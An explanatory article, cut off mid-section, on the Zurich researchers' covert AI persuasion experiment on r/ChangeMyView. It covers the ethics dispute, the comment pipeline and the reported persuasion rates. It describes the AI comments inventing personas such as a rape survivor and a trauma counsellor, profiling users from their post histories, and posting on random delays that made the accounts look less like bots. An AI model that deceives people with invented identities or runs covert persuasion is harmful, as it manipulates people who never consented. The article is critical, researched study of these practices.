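# The University of Zurich AI persuasion experiment on r/ChangeMyView: methods, reported results and what they show

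## What was the experiment, and how did it become public?

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView (CMV), a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The researchers wanted to measure how well large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can change the minds of people who believe they are talking to another person. They did not tell the forum's users or moderators until the posting had ended. The moderators disclosed the experiment on 26 April 2025, and within days Reddit had banned the accounts and the researchers had dropped their plan to publish.

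The publicly known results come from *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an anonymous extended abstract (from here on, the draft) that no full paper followed. In the draft, the researchers reported that their comments changed minds three to six times as often as ordinary users' comments.

### How the forum works

Kal Turnbull founded CMV in 2013, when he was 17, and it had about 3.8 million users by the time of the disclosure. The user who starts a thread, the original poster (OP), must explain the reasoning behind their view and be willing to reply within three hours, according to a report on South Carolina Public Radio (2017).

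A comment must challenge at least one aspect of the OP's view or ask a clarifying question, as a moderator explained to The Next Web (2019). This rule applies only to root-level comments, meaning direct replies to the original post. Further down the thread, users may agree with the OP or argue among themselves. The researchers took the rule to mean that every root-level comment is a genuine attempt to change the OP's view. That is roughly right, although users who only ask a clarifying question are hardly trying to change it.

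When a comment shifts someone's view, that person replies to it with the Greek letter delta (∆) or types "!delta", and a bot credits the commenter with a point. One moderator described the system in a letter reprinted in Econlib's *change my view* (2015), and recommended it to academics because it leaves a tally of thousands of debates. The OP gives most of the deltas that matter for this experiment, but any reader whose view has changed, even partly, may give one. In a thread that the researchers reproduced in the draft, an OP argues that teachers of hard-to-staff subjects should earn more. One commenter replies that unequal pay would breed resentment between colleagues, and the OP awards a delta for pointing out factors the OP had ignored. Another commenter, after an exchange with the OP, suggests higher pay for all teachers and gets a delta for that. The OP does not renounce the original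 proposal in either reply.

CMV also forbids undisclosed AI-generated content and bots. The moderators stated this rule in their announcement of the experiment, the CMV Mod Team's *META* (2025), and counted every one of the researchers' comments as a violation. In the same post, they had to reassure users that Rule 3 would not stop them from discussing the fake accounts there, which suggests that users could not freely voice such suspicions in ordinary threads. The researchers wrote in their draft that no user ever raised the concern that AI had written their comments, and took this as a sign of how hard AI text is to spot. But users may have had suspicions and hesitated to voice them, which weakens this evidence.

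### From ethics review to disclosure

The university's Ethics Committee of the Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan in April 2024, a university spokeswoman said in Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). The experiment was one of four studies in a project on whether AI could reduce polarization in "value-based political discourse". The committee considered this study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers later gave the moderators an approval number, 24.04.01. The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) reports that the committee first heard of the study only a month or so before the scandal. That is probably a mistake, because the university gave April 2024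 to more than one outlet and the approval number seems to encode the same month.

Posting began in November. The researchers said they started with 34 accounts, 21 of which were shadow-banned within two weeks, according to The Washington Post's *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (2025). A shadow-ban hides an account's posts from everyone else without closing the account. The researchers said the remaining 13 accounts produced 10 to 15 posts a day, which they argued was negligible compared with the forum's 7,000 a day. If that figure is for all 13 together, four months of posting would yield 1,200 to 1,800 comments, which fits the moderators' count of about 1,700.

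Other counts differ. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) reports 1,532 comments in 1,515 threads, based on an archive of the comments that the moderators later released with Reddit's permission. The Zurich researchers' draft reports only 1,061 posts, but they wrote it while the experiment was still running, which may explain part of the gap.

On 17 March 2025 the researchers wrote to the moderators. They described the message as the disclosure step of an approved study, linked to the draft and listed their accounts. They also asked to "debrief" the forum by telling its users what had happened. One moderator told The Atlantic that the researchers seemed surprised by how badly the moderators took it. The moderators asked the researchers to apologise and not to publish. The researchers refused, and more than a month of correspondence followed.

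That month, the moderators filed an ethics complaint with the university. They asked it to advise against publication, review how the study was approved, apologise publicly and require researchers to get moderators' explicit permission before any future study that involves interacting with users. The chair of the faculty's ethics commission replied that a careful investigation had taken place and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. The chair added that the commission had no legal power to block publication. The university also considered blocking it disproportionate because, in its view, the project had yielded "important insights" and the risks were minimal. The warning came before the public outcry, but the university confirmed it to the press only afterwards.

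The moderators were dissatisfied and went public on Saturday 26 April. They withheld the researchers' names at the researchers' request and listed the 13 accounts that were still active. They locked the AI comments but left them up so users could read them in context.

The researchers had collected their data before anyone on the forum knew there was a study, and the backlash stopped them from publishing the results. Later accounts often say that it cut the experiment itself short. Even Jaidka and Ahmed call the experiment "discontinued" in their title and "halted following ethical backlash" in their abstract, though they explain in the body of the paper that it had already concluded when the moderators and users objected. The timing affects how to read the results, because stopping the experiment midway would have truncated the sample, and there is no sign of that here.

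### The dispute over consent

The researchers told the moderators that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. In replies on Reddit quoted by The Washington Post, they explained that earlier studies of AI persuasion had relied on artificial settings, often with paid participants. They argued that people who have consented to such a study cannot show how they would respond to a real propagandist, when they would not know that anyone was trying to persuade them. The researchers also pointed out that people on CMV ask for arguments against their own views, and that a member of the team had read each comment before it was posted to make sure it was harmless. They admitted breaking the forum's rule on AI and apologised, but thought the subject was important enough to justify it.

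The point about awareness has some merit, since researchers can't test covert persuasion on people who know about the test. But they could still have asked the moderators, as other researchers have done on Reddit. *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) studied a chatbot that talked with users who had posted toxic comments. The team approached the moderators of 58 Reddit communities, of which only seven agreed to take part, and recruited 893 participants. That study did not depend on secrecy, so it cannot show that any moderators would have agreed to a covert one. CMV's moderators wrote that they would have declined. If the researchers had asked, they would almost certainly have been unable to use this forum, and the claim that the study was otherwise unfeasible rests largely on that.

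The manual review is less convincing as a safeguard. In comments that passed it, the AI claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and posed as a trauma counsellor and as a Black opponent of Black Lives Matter. The reviewers evidently did not consider false testimony of this kind harmful.

The CMV Mod Team objected above all to the researchers experimenting on people who had not agreed to it. They also objected to the deception and to the use of a second AI model to guess OPs' age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting histories. In one of the published instructions for that model, which appears in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the researchers falsely stated that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. The moderators argued that the damage went beyond individual users.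 They called CMV "a decidedly human space" and said that publication would reward the intrusion and encourage others to repeat it. They did not accept that the knowledge gained justified the harm, noting that OpenAI had studied AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of CMV data and no unwitting subjects. But one moderator told Retraction Watch, for *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), that the forum had taken part in a number of studies and was glad to help researchers who asked first.

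The moderators also said that the ethics commission had authorised "values based arguments", and that the researchers switched during the experiment to personalized and fine-tuned ones (fine-tuning means further training a model on chosen examples) without going back to the commission. Pursuit's *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person*, a commentary from the University of Melbourne, calls this a clear violation of ethical oversight. It may well be one, but there is little public evidence. The university's description of the project as being about "value-based" discourse fits the moderators' account, but its press statements do not address the switch. Retraction Watch found it unclear whether the researchers had changed their approach after the commission's advice. The moderators also quoted the researchers as citing a provision for group applications, which lets a team apply before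 the specifics of each study are settled. If the original application was that loose, the commission may never have seen a precise plan for the researchers to depart from.

The researchers and the university disagree about how far the committee had approved the experiment. The researchers said it had reviewed and approved their approach and had acknowledged that prior consent was impractical. The university emphasized the committee's advice and said that, because such advice is not legally binding, the researchers were responsible. The two accounts are partly compatible, since advice to inform participants "as much as possible" could allow a study that tells them nothing until the end. But the forum bans undisclosed AI, so the researchers went against the committee's advice to comply fully with the platform's rules, and the committee had no power to stop them.

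Scholars outside Zurich mostly sided with the moderators. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" and rejected the idea that deceiving an online community without consent is low-risk. She compared it unfavourably with Facebook's 2012 emotional-contagion study, in which the company altered users' news feeds for a week to see whether the tone of their own posts changed. She told The Atlantic that the Reddit case felt "a lot more personal". Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried about what would become of CMV if its users could no longer trust that they were arguing with people. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) adds the concern that companies have used earlier scandals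 to justify restricting independent research on their platforms.

The Geneva bioethicist Samia Hurst gave more specific conditions for an acceptable study in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She said researchers may sometimes do without consent if the risk is no greater than that of daily life, no other method can answer the question and the knowledge is worth having. They must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Research inside a community also needs permission from whoever is responsible for it, as a study in a school needs the school's, and Hurst thought CMV's moderators had that responsibility. The experiment fails at least two of her criteria, since the researchers never asked the moderators and the invented trauma counsellor probably raised the risk above that of daily life. Hurst conceded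 that she might not have foreseen such personas if she had been on the committee.

### What happened afterwards

On Monday 28 April, Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, wrote on the forum that the experiment was "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". He said Reddit had banned all the accounts and was preparing formal legal demands against the university and the research team. Lee also wrote that Reddit had not known about the work, but a company spokesperson claimed in Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure. These statements can both be true, because the early shadow-bans covered 21 of the 34 accounts, and a platform can catch fake accounts without knowing who runs them or why.

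The moderators made public the university's view that suppressing the work would be disproportionate. By 29 April, a few days later, the university was telling journalists that the researchers had decided on their own not to publish. The researchers closed public access to the draft, though Retraction Watch had kept a copy. They later posted a fuller apology, saying they regretted the distress they had caused, and promised never to use the dataset again. They have stayed anonymous. One of them wrote to a colleague at the university that the team was receiving dozens of death threats.

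The university promised a stricter review process in which ethics committees would coordinate with online communities before such experiments. It also said the relevant authorities would investigate the incidents and how the committee had assessed the study. As of December 2026, there is no public record of the investigation's findings, or of any lawsuit or settlement arising from Reddit's legal demands.

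## How were the AI comments written, and what identities did they claim?

The researchers left nearly all of the work to language models, which screened the posts, wrote the replies and picked the one to publish. Most of what is publicly known about this process comes from a single diagram and its caption in *Can AI Change Your View?*. The researchers also included some of the prompts in a preregistration (a study plan filed in advance), which journalists and bloggers quoted after the disclosure. The researchers may have changed the wording of those prompts before posting began.

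### From post to comment

The diagram uses the post about paying teachers of hard-to-staff subjects more as its example. In the first step, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked whether a reply would need knowledge from after December 2023, the earliest training cutoff among the models. It could search the web through Perplexity AI to help. The teacher post needs no recent news, so it passes. A post about the US election of November 2024 would presumably have failed. The filter kept the models from arguing about events missing from their training data, but it also excluded breaking news, where a propagandist may have the most to gain.

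The second step randomly assigned the post to one of three conditions: Generic, Personalization or Community Aligned. This was done within groups of posts that were similar in topic and readability. BERTopic, a program trained on older CMV posts, sorted the posts by topic, and the Flesch score measured readability from the length of words and sentences. Grouping the posts this way stops one condition from getting, for example, most of the posts on religion by chance, which makes real differences between the conditions easier to detect.

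The third step applied only to Personalization. A model read the OP's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. 404 Media reproduced the prompt, which is the one with the false statement about users' consent. The model wrote the location as free text and chose the other answers from short lists, including six age bands and three political labels (progressive, conservative and centrist). It could answer "unknown" to any of them. The prompt suggested clues such as mentions of college or retirement, regional slang and the forums the person visited. The researchers did not report in the draft how often the guesses were right or how often the model answered "unknown", so some "personalized" comments may have rested on a wrong or nearly empty profile.

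In the fourth step, the pipeline generated 16 candidate replies. For Generic and Personalization, it used a combination of three models released in 2024: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. For Community Aligned, it used a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had fine-tuned on CMV comments that had earned deltas before the experiment.

Another model then compared the 16 candidate replies in pairs in a single-elimination tournament, so the published reply had won four comparisons. The researchers did not name the judging model in the draft or show that it favoured the replies OPs would find most convincing. Few human commenters write 16 drafts, which matters when comparing their comments with the AI's.

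Finally, a semi-automated account posted the winning comment after a random delay, drawn from a normal distribution centred on 15 minutes, with a minimum of 10 minutes and a maximum of three hours. The delay presumably made the accounts look less like bots, and it was short enough that most comments arrived early, when the OP was likely to be reading replies. In the diagram, the reply to the teacher post opens with the argument that the proposal would make the shortage worse.

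The diagram has no step for continuing the conversation. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed analysed has almost exactly one comment per thread, which suggests that the AI rarely replied when an OP objected. However, the archive may be incomplete, because The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 1,783 comments, about 250 more than the archive holds. Some of those additional comments could be follow-up replies.

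The pre-analysis plan, as quoted in Munger's *do not worry about ethical implications*, allowed human review of comments "before or shortly after" publication, although the researchers later said that someone had read every comment before it was posted. If a reviewer found a comment ethically problematic, or if it mentioned that AI had written it, the team would delete it and discard the post from the data. The team may have been stricter in practice than the plan required. Still, the rule for deleting comments that disclosed AI authorship makes it less impressive that no user raised the suspicion of AI.

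The reviewers were also fairly permissive about content. The Atlantic quotes the researchers as saying that none of the comments "advocate for harmful positions", but The Decoder describes one arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The task probably explains some of this, because the AI had to argue against whatever the OP believed. Its topics ranged from pit bulls and living with one's parents to the theory that the 9/11 attacks involved a controlled demolition.

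### What the three conditions can separate

The cleanest comparison is between Generic and Personalization, because both used the same three models and the same kind of tournament. A difference in their persuasive rates would show what the guessed profile added. But this is a narrow test of personalization, because the model that wrote the reply received only five broad attributes, and a determined campaign could learn much more from 100 posts and comments. Even if those attributes made little difference, a fuller profile might have made more.

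The Decoder sees a conflict between the researchers' defence and their plan. The researchers reportedly said that they had used only broad attributes, with a two-step process to protect privacy, while the plan instructed the AI to use personal information to be more persuasive. The two seem compatible if "personal information" meant the five guesses. One model read the posting history, and another used a short summary of it to persuade. It is unclear whether this meaningfully protected anyone's privacy.

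Community Aligned is harder to interpret because, besides the fine-tuning, it differed from Generic in using one model instead of three, so the judge chose from 16 candidates that were probably more alike. In the draft, Community Aligned had the lowest persuasive rate of the three conditions. Perhaps the fine-tuning made the arguments worse, or perhaps Claude and Llama wrote better ones than GPT-4o. A fourth condition using only ordinary GPT-4o would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

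The CMV Mod Team argued more broadly that using several models cast doubt on the findings. This objection is too strong for Generic and Personalization, because the two conditions used the same mix of models, so the mix does not bias a comparison between them. However, the results cannot be credited to any particular model. The objection is strongest for Community Aligned, where the choice of models changed along with the treatment.

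Every condition used the tournament and the short delay, and the researchers described no condition that barred the AI from inventing a persona, so the experiment cannot show how much any of these features contributed. The researchers also did not randomly assign any posts to human commenters, so the randomization supports comparisons among the three kinds of AI comment but not between AI and human comments.

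### The invented identities

The researchers planned for the model to use personas. Willison (2025), in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, quotes a planned prompt that let the model use any persuasive strategy except deception and "lying about facts and real events". The next sentence allowed it to "make up a persona" and share details of its past experiences. The prompt also instructed the model to adapt its strategy to the other person's tone, and suggested logic, evidence, emotional appeals, personal stories and building rapport.

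The first two instructions are hard to follow together. People in a debate use their experiences as evidence, so an invented experience is often also a false claim about the world. In one comment quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the AI claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter and to have "seen firsthand" how a "men vs women" narrative hurts the most vulnerable. The only evidence that sentence offers for the harm is the persona's experience, which was invented.

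Besides the rape survivor, the trauma counsellor and the Black opponent of Black Lives Matter, the moderators listed a patient who had received substandard care in a foreign hospital. They also cited one comment for its content rather than for a false identity, because it accused members of a religious group of causing hundreds of deaths. The Decoder also lists a former surrogate mother, who argued against a ban on paid surrogacy, and doctors, lawyers and veterans.

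Some of these invented people argued against the side readers might expect them to take. The supposed rape victim was a man who said that a 22-year-old woman had abused him when he was 15. Replying to a post about sexual violence against men, he twice told the original poster that he agreed with them, and said he was tired of hearing demands for equal time for male issues because women suffer more often and more severely. The supposed Black man called being Black one of the best topics for a "victim game". In a comment that Willison quotes, a man with a Hispanic wife said that none of her relatives had ever voted Republican, but that almost all of them were "very tight on immigration control". Concessions like these can be persuasive because the speaker seems to have no motive for making them up. Journalists and moderators chose these examples because they were striking, so the examples are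 a poor guide to how often the AI used this tactic.

It isn't clear which conditions produced the personas. The Decoder suggests that they belonged to Personalization, but that condition gave the model information about the OP, which it didn't need to invent a persona. The fine-tuned model is another plausible source, since it was trained on successful human comments, many of which presumably include personal stories. The comment about statutory rape, with its "lol" and closing smiley, reads more like a forum user's than a standard chatbot's.

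### How common the personas were

Jaidka and Ahmed provide the best available estimate. They had Llama 3.3 70B, another of Meta's models, read each of the 1,532 archived comments separately, label it using written definitions, and quote the words that justified each label. The labels covered identity claims, ways of establishing authority, and reasoning that exploits common cognitive biases.

| What the comment contained | Comments | Share of archive |
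|---|---:|---:|
| Identity adoption: a first-person claim to an identity | 657 | 42.9% |
| Identity targeting: a reference to the other person's identity | 707 | 46.1% |
| Experiential authority: an appeal to the writer's own experience | 991 | 64.7% |
| External authority: an appeal to studies, laws, reports or similar sources | 1,146 | 74.8% |
| Credentials: a claim to formal training or expertise | 59 | 3.9% |

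The categories overlap, and 67.2% of comments had at least one of the two identity labels. Identity adoption covers jobs, demographic groups, and experiences such as surviving abuse or emigrating, so most of the 657 comments may not resemble the examples that made the news. Appeals to experience were even more common, because a writer can describe an experience without claiming an identity. In one comment, the AI claimed to work in tech and to have met construction workers who explained social issues better than most political analysts. Claims to formal expertise were rare, so the fake doctors and lawyers were probably not typical.

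These figures also count against The Decoder's suggestion. If the random assignment was roughly even, about a third of the comments came from Personalization. Even if all of them included a persona, they could not account for 42.9% of the archive. Some personas must therefore have come from Generic or Community Aligned, unless the machine labelling greatly overcounted identity adoption.

Jaidka and Ahmed checked the identity label on 100 comments, 50 with it and 50 without, and found no systematic errors. They did not check the authority labels on this archive, relying instead on an earlier validation of the same coding scheme on CMV, so the 64.7% and 74.8% figures are less certain than they look. The paper's high agreement statistics cover only the cognitive-bias labels. Two human raters agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835, and with the machine at 0.895 and 0.920, where 1 is perfect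 agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Jaidka and Ahmed acknowledge that these values are probably too high, because they measured agreement on the same 400 cases they had used to improve the instructions.

The figure for identity targeting, 46.1% of comments, needs the most caution. It is meant to count references to characteristics of the person the AI was addressing. But in three of the four positive examples that Jaidka and Ahmed print, the machine marked groups under discussion: teenagers, Eastern and Abrahamic religions, and Americans and Europeans. The OP may have belonged to one of these groups, but a comment about teenagers is not necessarily aimed at a teenager, so the figure can't be read as the share of comments that used a profile of the OP.

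A comment got the external authority label if it appealed to a source, whether or not the source was real or accurately described. Jaidka and Ahmed did not check the facts, so their count can't show whether the models followed the instruction not to lie about them.

Jaidka and Ahmed also conclude that the AI wrote very differently from people on CMV. Earlier studies had found that most human counter-arguments make no claim to authority, and that those making one cite experience more often than outside sources. Agreement and disagreement were about equally common in human comments, whereas 93.3% of the AI comments contained some disagreement and 72.6% some agreement. The difference in authority claims is large enough that some of it is probably real. But the human figures come from other samples, and Jaidka and Ahmed leave it to future work to compare the AI comments with human ones in the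 same threads. The AI comments were also fairly long, with a median of 226 words, which left more room for appeals to authority. The high rate of disagreement is hardly surprising given the forum's rule for root-level comments.

The archive does not label comments by condition or model, so Jaidka and Ahmed could not test whether personalized comments used more personas than generic ones, or whether the fine-tuned model told more stories. They also did not compare how often comments with and without personas changed someone's mind. They mention that the accounts' publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 deltas each, but these totals do not show which comments earned the deltas. Even matching deltas to individual comments would leave some doubt about whether personal stories made comments more persuasive, because the AI may have told them more often on topics where OPs were easier to persuade.

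## What persuasive rates were reported, and is the comparison with humans fair?

The researchers measured success by the persuasive rate, the share of comments that received a delta. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports this rate for each AI condition and for ordinary users, and ranks the AI conditions against individual commenters.

| Comments | Persuasive rate | 95% interval | Ratio to human baseline | Share of "all users" outperformed | Share of "experts" outperformed |
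|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Personalization | 18.0% | 13–25% | 6.7 | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% | 6.2 | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Community Aligned | 9.0% | 5–14% | 3.3 | 88.9% | 75.4% |
| Human baseline | 2.7% | 2–3% | 1 | | |

Each ratio is a condition's rate divided by the baseline, and the researchers summarized the ratios as "between three and six times". They did not report how many posts each condition had, but the intervals fit only if each had between 140 and 185 of the 478 posts analysed. If the groups were equal, the rates correspond to about 29 deltas for Personalization, 27 for Generic and 14 for Community Aligned, or 70 in all.

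Personalization beat Generic by about two deltas, or 1.2 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly −7 to +10, so the guessed profiles may have helped considerably, done nothing or made the comments somewhat less persuasive. The researchers would have needed more than 15,000 posts in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 1.2 points. The gap is too small to support The Decoder's heading, "Personalized AI showed the highest persuasive power". The evidence that Community Aligned did worse than the other two is stronger, but still not very secure. It trailed Generic by 7.8 points, with an interval from just above zero to 15.

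### The percentile ranks

For the ranks, the researchers calculated a separate persuasive rate for each user who had posted at least 30 comments on CMV in the year before the experiment. The table calls this group "all users", though it excludes occasional commenters. The "experts" are the users in this group who had also earned at least 30 deltas before that year began. The researchers reported that other thresholds gave similar results, and that the forum's overall rate in that year did not differ significantly from the rate during the experiment (p = 0.10).

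The ranks are less precise than their decimals suggest. If Generic's true rate were 12%, the bottom of its interval, it would outperform between 89% and 99% of all users, and between 75% and 97% of experts. About a quarter of the experts did better than Community Aligned, and nearly 2% did better than Personalization, which contradicts the researchers' statement that their AI surpassed "all previously known benchmarks of human persuasiveness".

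They also wrote that Personalization's rank was "critically approaching" thresholds that experts associate with existential risk from AI, citing *Levels of AGI*, a 2024 paper that grades AI systems against skilled people. Munger calls the 99th-percentile claim "completely meaningless" because the researchers controlled for neither truth nor effort. That goes a little far, since the rank does show how rarely regular commenters earn deltas at this rate. But it only reflects awards on one forum, so it is a poor basis for any claim about existential risk.

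### How the researchers counted human successes

The comparison with humans is observational because the researchers randomized posts only among the AI conditions and took the human rate from comments people had chosen to write. People and AI accounts could have differed in which threads they answered, how quickly they replied and how much work went into each comment, and any of these differences could explain part of the gap in persuasion rates.

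The baseline includes only root-level comments, and the researchers counted one as successful if a delta appeared anywhere in the replies below it. In the thread about teachers' pay, for example, the second commenter earned a delta only after an exchange with the OP, but their opening comment would count as successful. This rule helps humans, who can recover from a weak start, whereas the AI rarely wrote a second comment. The researchers did not make clear whether they applied the same rule to AI comments. Even if they did, it would not disadvantage humans.

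The way the rates were averaged is a bigger concern. The AI usually left one comment per thread, so each thread counts about equally towards its rate. The human rate pools all comments, so busy threads count for much more. Suppose one thread has 10 human comments and another has 90, and each produces one delta. The pooled rate is 2%, but a person who commented once in each thread, with average success for that thread, would expect a rate of 5.6%. Original posters in busy threads probably reward a smaller share of comments, because they can't answer everyone. If so, 2.7% understates how well an ordinary person would have done in the AI's position. The researchers mentioned no adjustment for this.

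It is also unclear which threads the human comments came from. An interval of 2% to 3% implies a sample of at most about 45,000 comments. The researchers put the whole forum's volume at 7,000 posts a day, or more than 800,000 over four months, so they probably used a subset. They may have used only threads where the AI also commented. That would be a fairer comparison, because the same original posters would have judged both, but it would not remove the averaging problem.

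*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) gives a much higher human baseline, stating in a list of key terms that 10–15% of CMV counterarguments typically receive deltas. Against that baseline, Personalization and Generic would have only a small advantage over people, and Community Aligned would do worse. However, the figure is hard to reconcile with the Zurich data, in which almost 89% of frequent commenters had a rate below 9%. The two numbers probably describe different samples. For instance, a dataset limited to threads in which the OP awarded at least one delta would have a much higher success rate than the whole forum.

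### The discarded posts

The researchers commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478. They dropped the other 583 (55%) because the posts had since been deleted. They did not report whether the original posters or the moderators deleted them, or how many came from each condition.

Munger considers this a classic case of post-treatment bias, the distortion that arises when researchers drop cases because of something that happened after the treatment. He thinks the AI was probably more persuasive in the threads that survived, which "could explain the entirety of the effect". This is plausible because OPs who were never going to reconsider may have been quicker to delete their posts, or may have broken the forum's rules and had them removed. The bias could also run the other way, if some OPs deleted a post because a reply had convinced them it was wrong.

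Reddit users often delete their posts. Reagle (2023), in *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts*, found that users deleted roughly half of all submissions to three popular forums for advice and personal dilemmas, mostly within the first day or week. CMV is a different kind of forum, but the comparison makes it less likely that the AI comments drove people to delete their posts. The three conditions also ended up with fairly similar numbers of posts, so deletion probably did not differ greatly between them. Neither point resolves Munger's objection, though. Even if the AI caused no deletions, excluding deleted posts would inflate its rate if the OPs of those posts were less likely to award deltas.

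The researchers did not publish a worst-case estimate, but the draft's figures allow one. If the groups were equal in size, the 478 analysed posts produced about 70 deltas. If the AI earned none in the 583 discarded posts, its overall rate would be 70 out of 1,061, or 6.6%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 8%. That is less than half the 14.6% in the analysed posts, but still 2.4 times the human baseline of 2.7%. By condition, the rates would be about 8.1% for Personalization, 7.6% for Generic and 4.0% for Community Aligned, and the interval for Community Aligned would include the human baseline. The deletions alone therefore cannot explain the advantage of Personalization and Generic over humans, but they could explain that of Community Aligned.

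This calculation assumes that the 2.7% human rate holds for all 1,061 threads. If the researchers calculated that baseline from surviving threads only, people probably did worse in the deleted ones too, and the true gap would be wider than the worst case suggests. But if the averaging problem is serious, the gap could be much narrower. A human rate of around 6% per thread would leave almost no AI advantage in the worst case. The evidence for some AI advantage is fairly strong if the loss of posts is the only problem, but considerably weaker if both problems are large.

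### Comments outside the analysed sample

The Decoder later reported 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, a rate of 7.7%, which gives a rough check on the worst case. The number of deltas is plausible because it would average about 10.5 for each of the 13 accounts that Reddit had not hidden, within the publicly reported range of 6 to 12.

If about 70 of those deltas came from the 478 analysed posts, the other 1,305 comments earned about 67, a rate of roughly 5%. The AI did much better in the sample the researchers kept, as Munger's objection would predict. But the comments they left out still did almost twice as well as the human baseline. These figures are rough, because some comments may have been follow-up replies or earned more than one delta.

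Many of the additional comments may also have had no readers. Jaidka and Ahmed found comments from 33 accounts in the moderators' archive, so the archive must include at least 20 of the 21 accounts that Reddit had hidden. Pursuit describes those 21 accounts as removed, but the researchers wrote in Reddit posts, reported by The Washington Post, that the accounts were shadow-banned. A comment that nobody can see cannot earn a delta, so including these comments lowers the AI's apparent rate. The archive also covers five Reddit forums, only one of which is CMV.

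The totals may disagree partly because the researchers left the hidden accounts' comments out of the draft's count of 1,061 posts. The total of 1,783 is about 720 higher. At 10 to 15 comments a day, the active accounts would have needed at least 48 days to write that many, so comments posted after the draft was written probably explain only part of the difference. The moderators' figure of about 1,700 could be a rounded or slightly earlier version of the larger total. The archive's count of 1,532 is harder to explain, although some comments may have disappeared before the moderators compiled it.

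### Reply speed and choice of posts

The AI replied soon after a post appeared, so it usually faced few rival comments. A person who joined the thread the next day would have had a much worse chance of persuading the poster. The researchers anticipated this objection and reported that their results held when they controlled for the time between a post and each comment. This is a reasonable answer, but they gave it in one sentence without the adjusted rates, so readers cannot tell whether the gap between the AI and humans shrank.

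The AI also skipped posts that required knowledge of events after December 2023. If the researchers left such posts in the human baseline, and if OPs rarely changed their minds about recent news, the comparison would favour the AI. But this could explain the whole gap only under extreme conditions. People would have matched the AI's 14.6% on the posts it was allowed to answer only if those posts drew no more than about 18% of all human comments and people earned no deltas on the rest. The researchers also reported consistent results across topics and levels of readability. People can also pick threads they know something about or OPs who seem open to persuasion, an advantage the AI mostly lacked because the researchers filtered its posts only by date and assigned them to conditions at random.

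The Pursuit commentary objects that the researchers did not control for bots and trolls, and suggests that the AI may have been persuading other AI systems. Some original posters may well have been bots, but this would explain the gap only if they awarded deltas much more readily to the researchers' AI than to people, and there is no evidence of that. Trolls are a more realistic problem, because if the human baseline includes their comments, part of the AI's advantage comes from comparing it with people who were not seriously trying to persuade anyone.

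### Invented experiences

After reading the prompt that allowed personas, Willison questioned whether the study was a credible comparison of AI and humans. He suggested that people free to invent a life story might do just as well. Anonymous Reddit users can also lie, but presumably most do not invent a new past for each argument. The AI could give itself whatever experience suited the post.

The researchers had no condition without personas, but a rough calculation shows how persuasive the invented identities would have had to be to account for the result. About 43% of the archived comments claimed an identity. If the analysed comments had the same share, and those without a claimed identity did no better than the human baseline, the comments with one would have needed a persuasive rate of about 30% to produce the overall 14.6%. Appeals to the writer's own experience, a broader measure,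 appeared in about 65% of comments, which lowers the required rate to about 21%. Both rates are higher than those of nearly all the experts, so invented experiences probably do not explain the whole gap. They could still explain a good part of it, and Willison is right that the researchers could not separate their effect from that of the rest of the writing.

### Effort and length

Munger's point about effort is harder to dismiss, because few people on a forum will write as much as a language model can. Half of the AI's comments had between 200 and 256 words. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) looked at replies to 25 posts asking for advice and found that top Reddit comments averaged 113 words, while GPT-4o's averaged 191. CMV users may write longer comments than people giving advice, so the gap there could be smaller. A longer comment can make more points, and an OP needs to accept only one to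 award a delta. The researchers did not report controlling for length.

The comparison with experts is a little fairer, because people who have earned 30 deltas presumably know how to argue and often make the effort. But even they may write many of their comments quickly. The researchers also did not say whether the individual rates included replies deeper in a thread. Such replies need not challenge the OP, so including them would make the experts look less persuasive than they are.

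The AI also selected each comment from 16 drafts. How much this helped depends on how well the judging model's rankings matched what persuades OPs. If they were unrelated, the tournament amounted to picking a draft at random. If they matched well, the published comment was better than a typical attempt by the same models, while most of the human comments were probably first drafts.

A study of what AI accounts could achieve on a real forum should include these advantages, because a propagandist could also produce long comments and discard 15 out of 16 drafts at almost no cost. But they are a problem for the researchers' broader claim that AI surpasses human persuaders, which calls for a comparison with people who are trying hard to win. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with highly incentivized opponents, including professional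 canvassers and championship debaters, and the AI systems were still more persuasive.

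## What does a delta measure, and do studies with other measures agree?

Even if the comparison with humans were fair, the persuasive rate would show only how often comments earned deltas. How much that matters depends on what a delta records and whether AI is also more persuasive than people in studies that measure opinions or behaviour directly.

### The case for the delta

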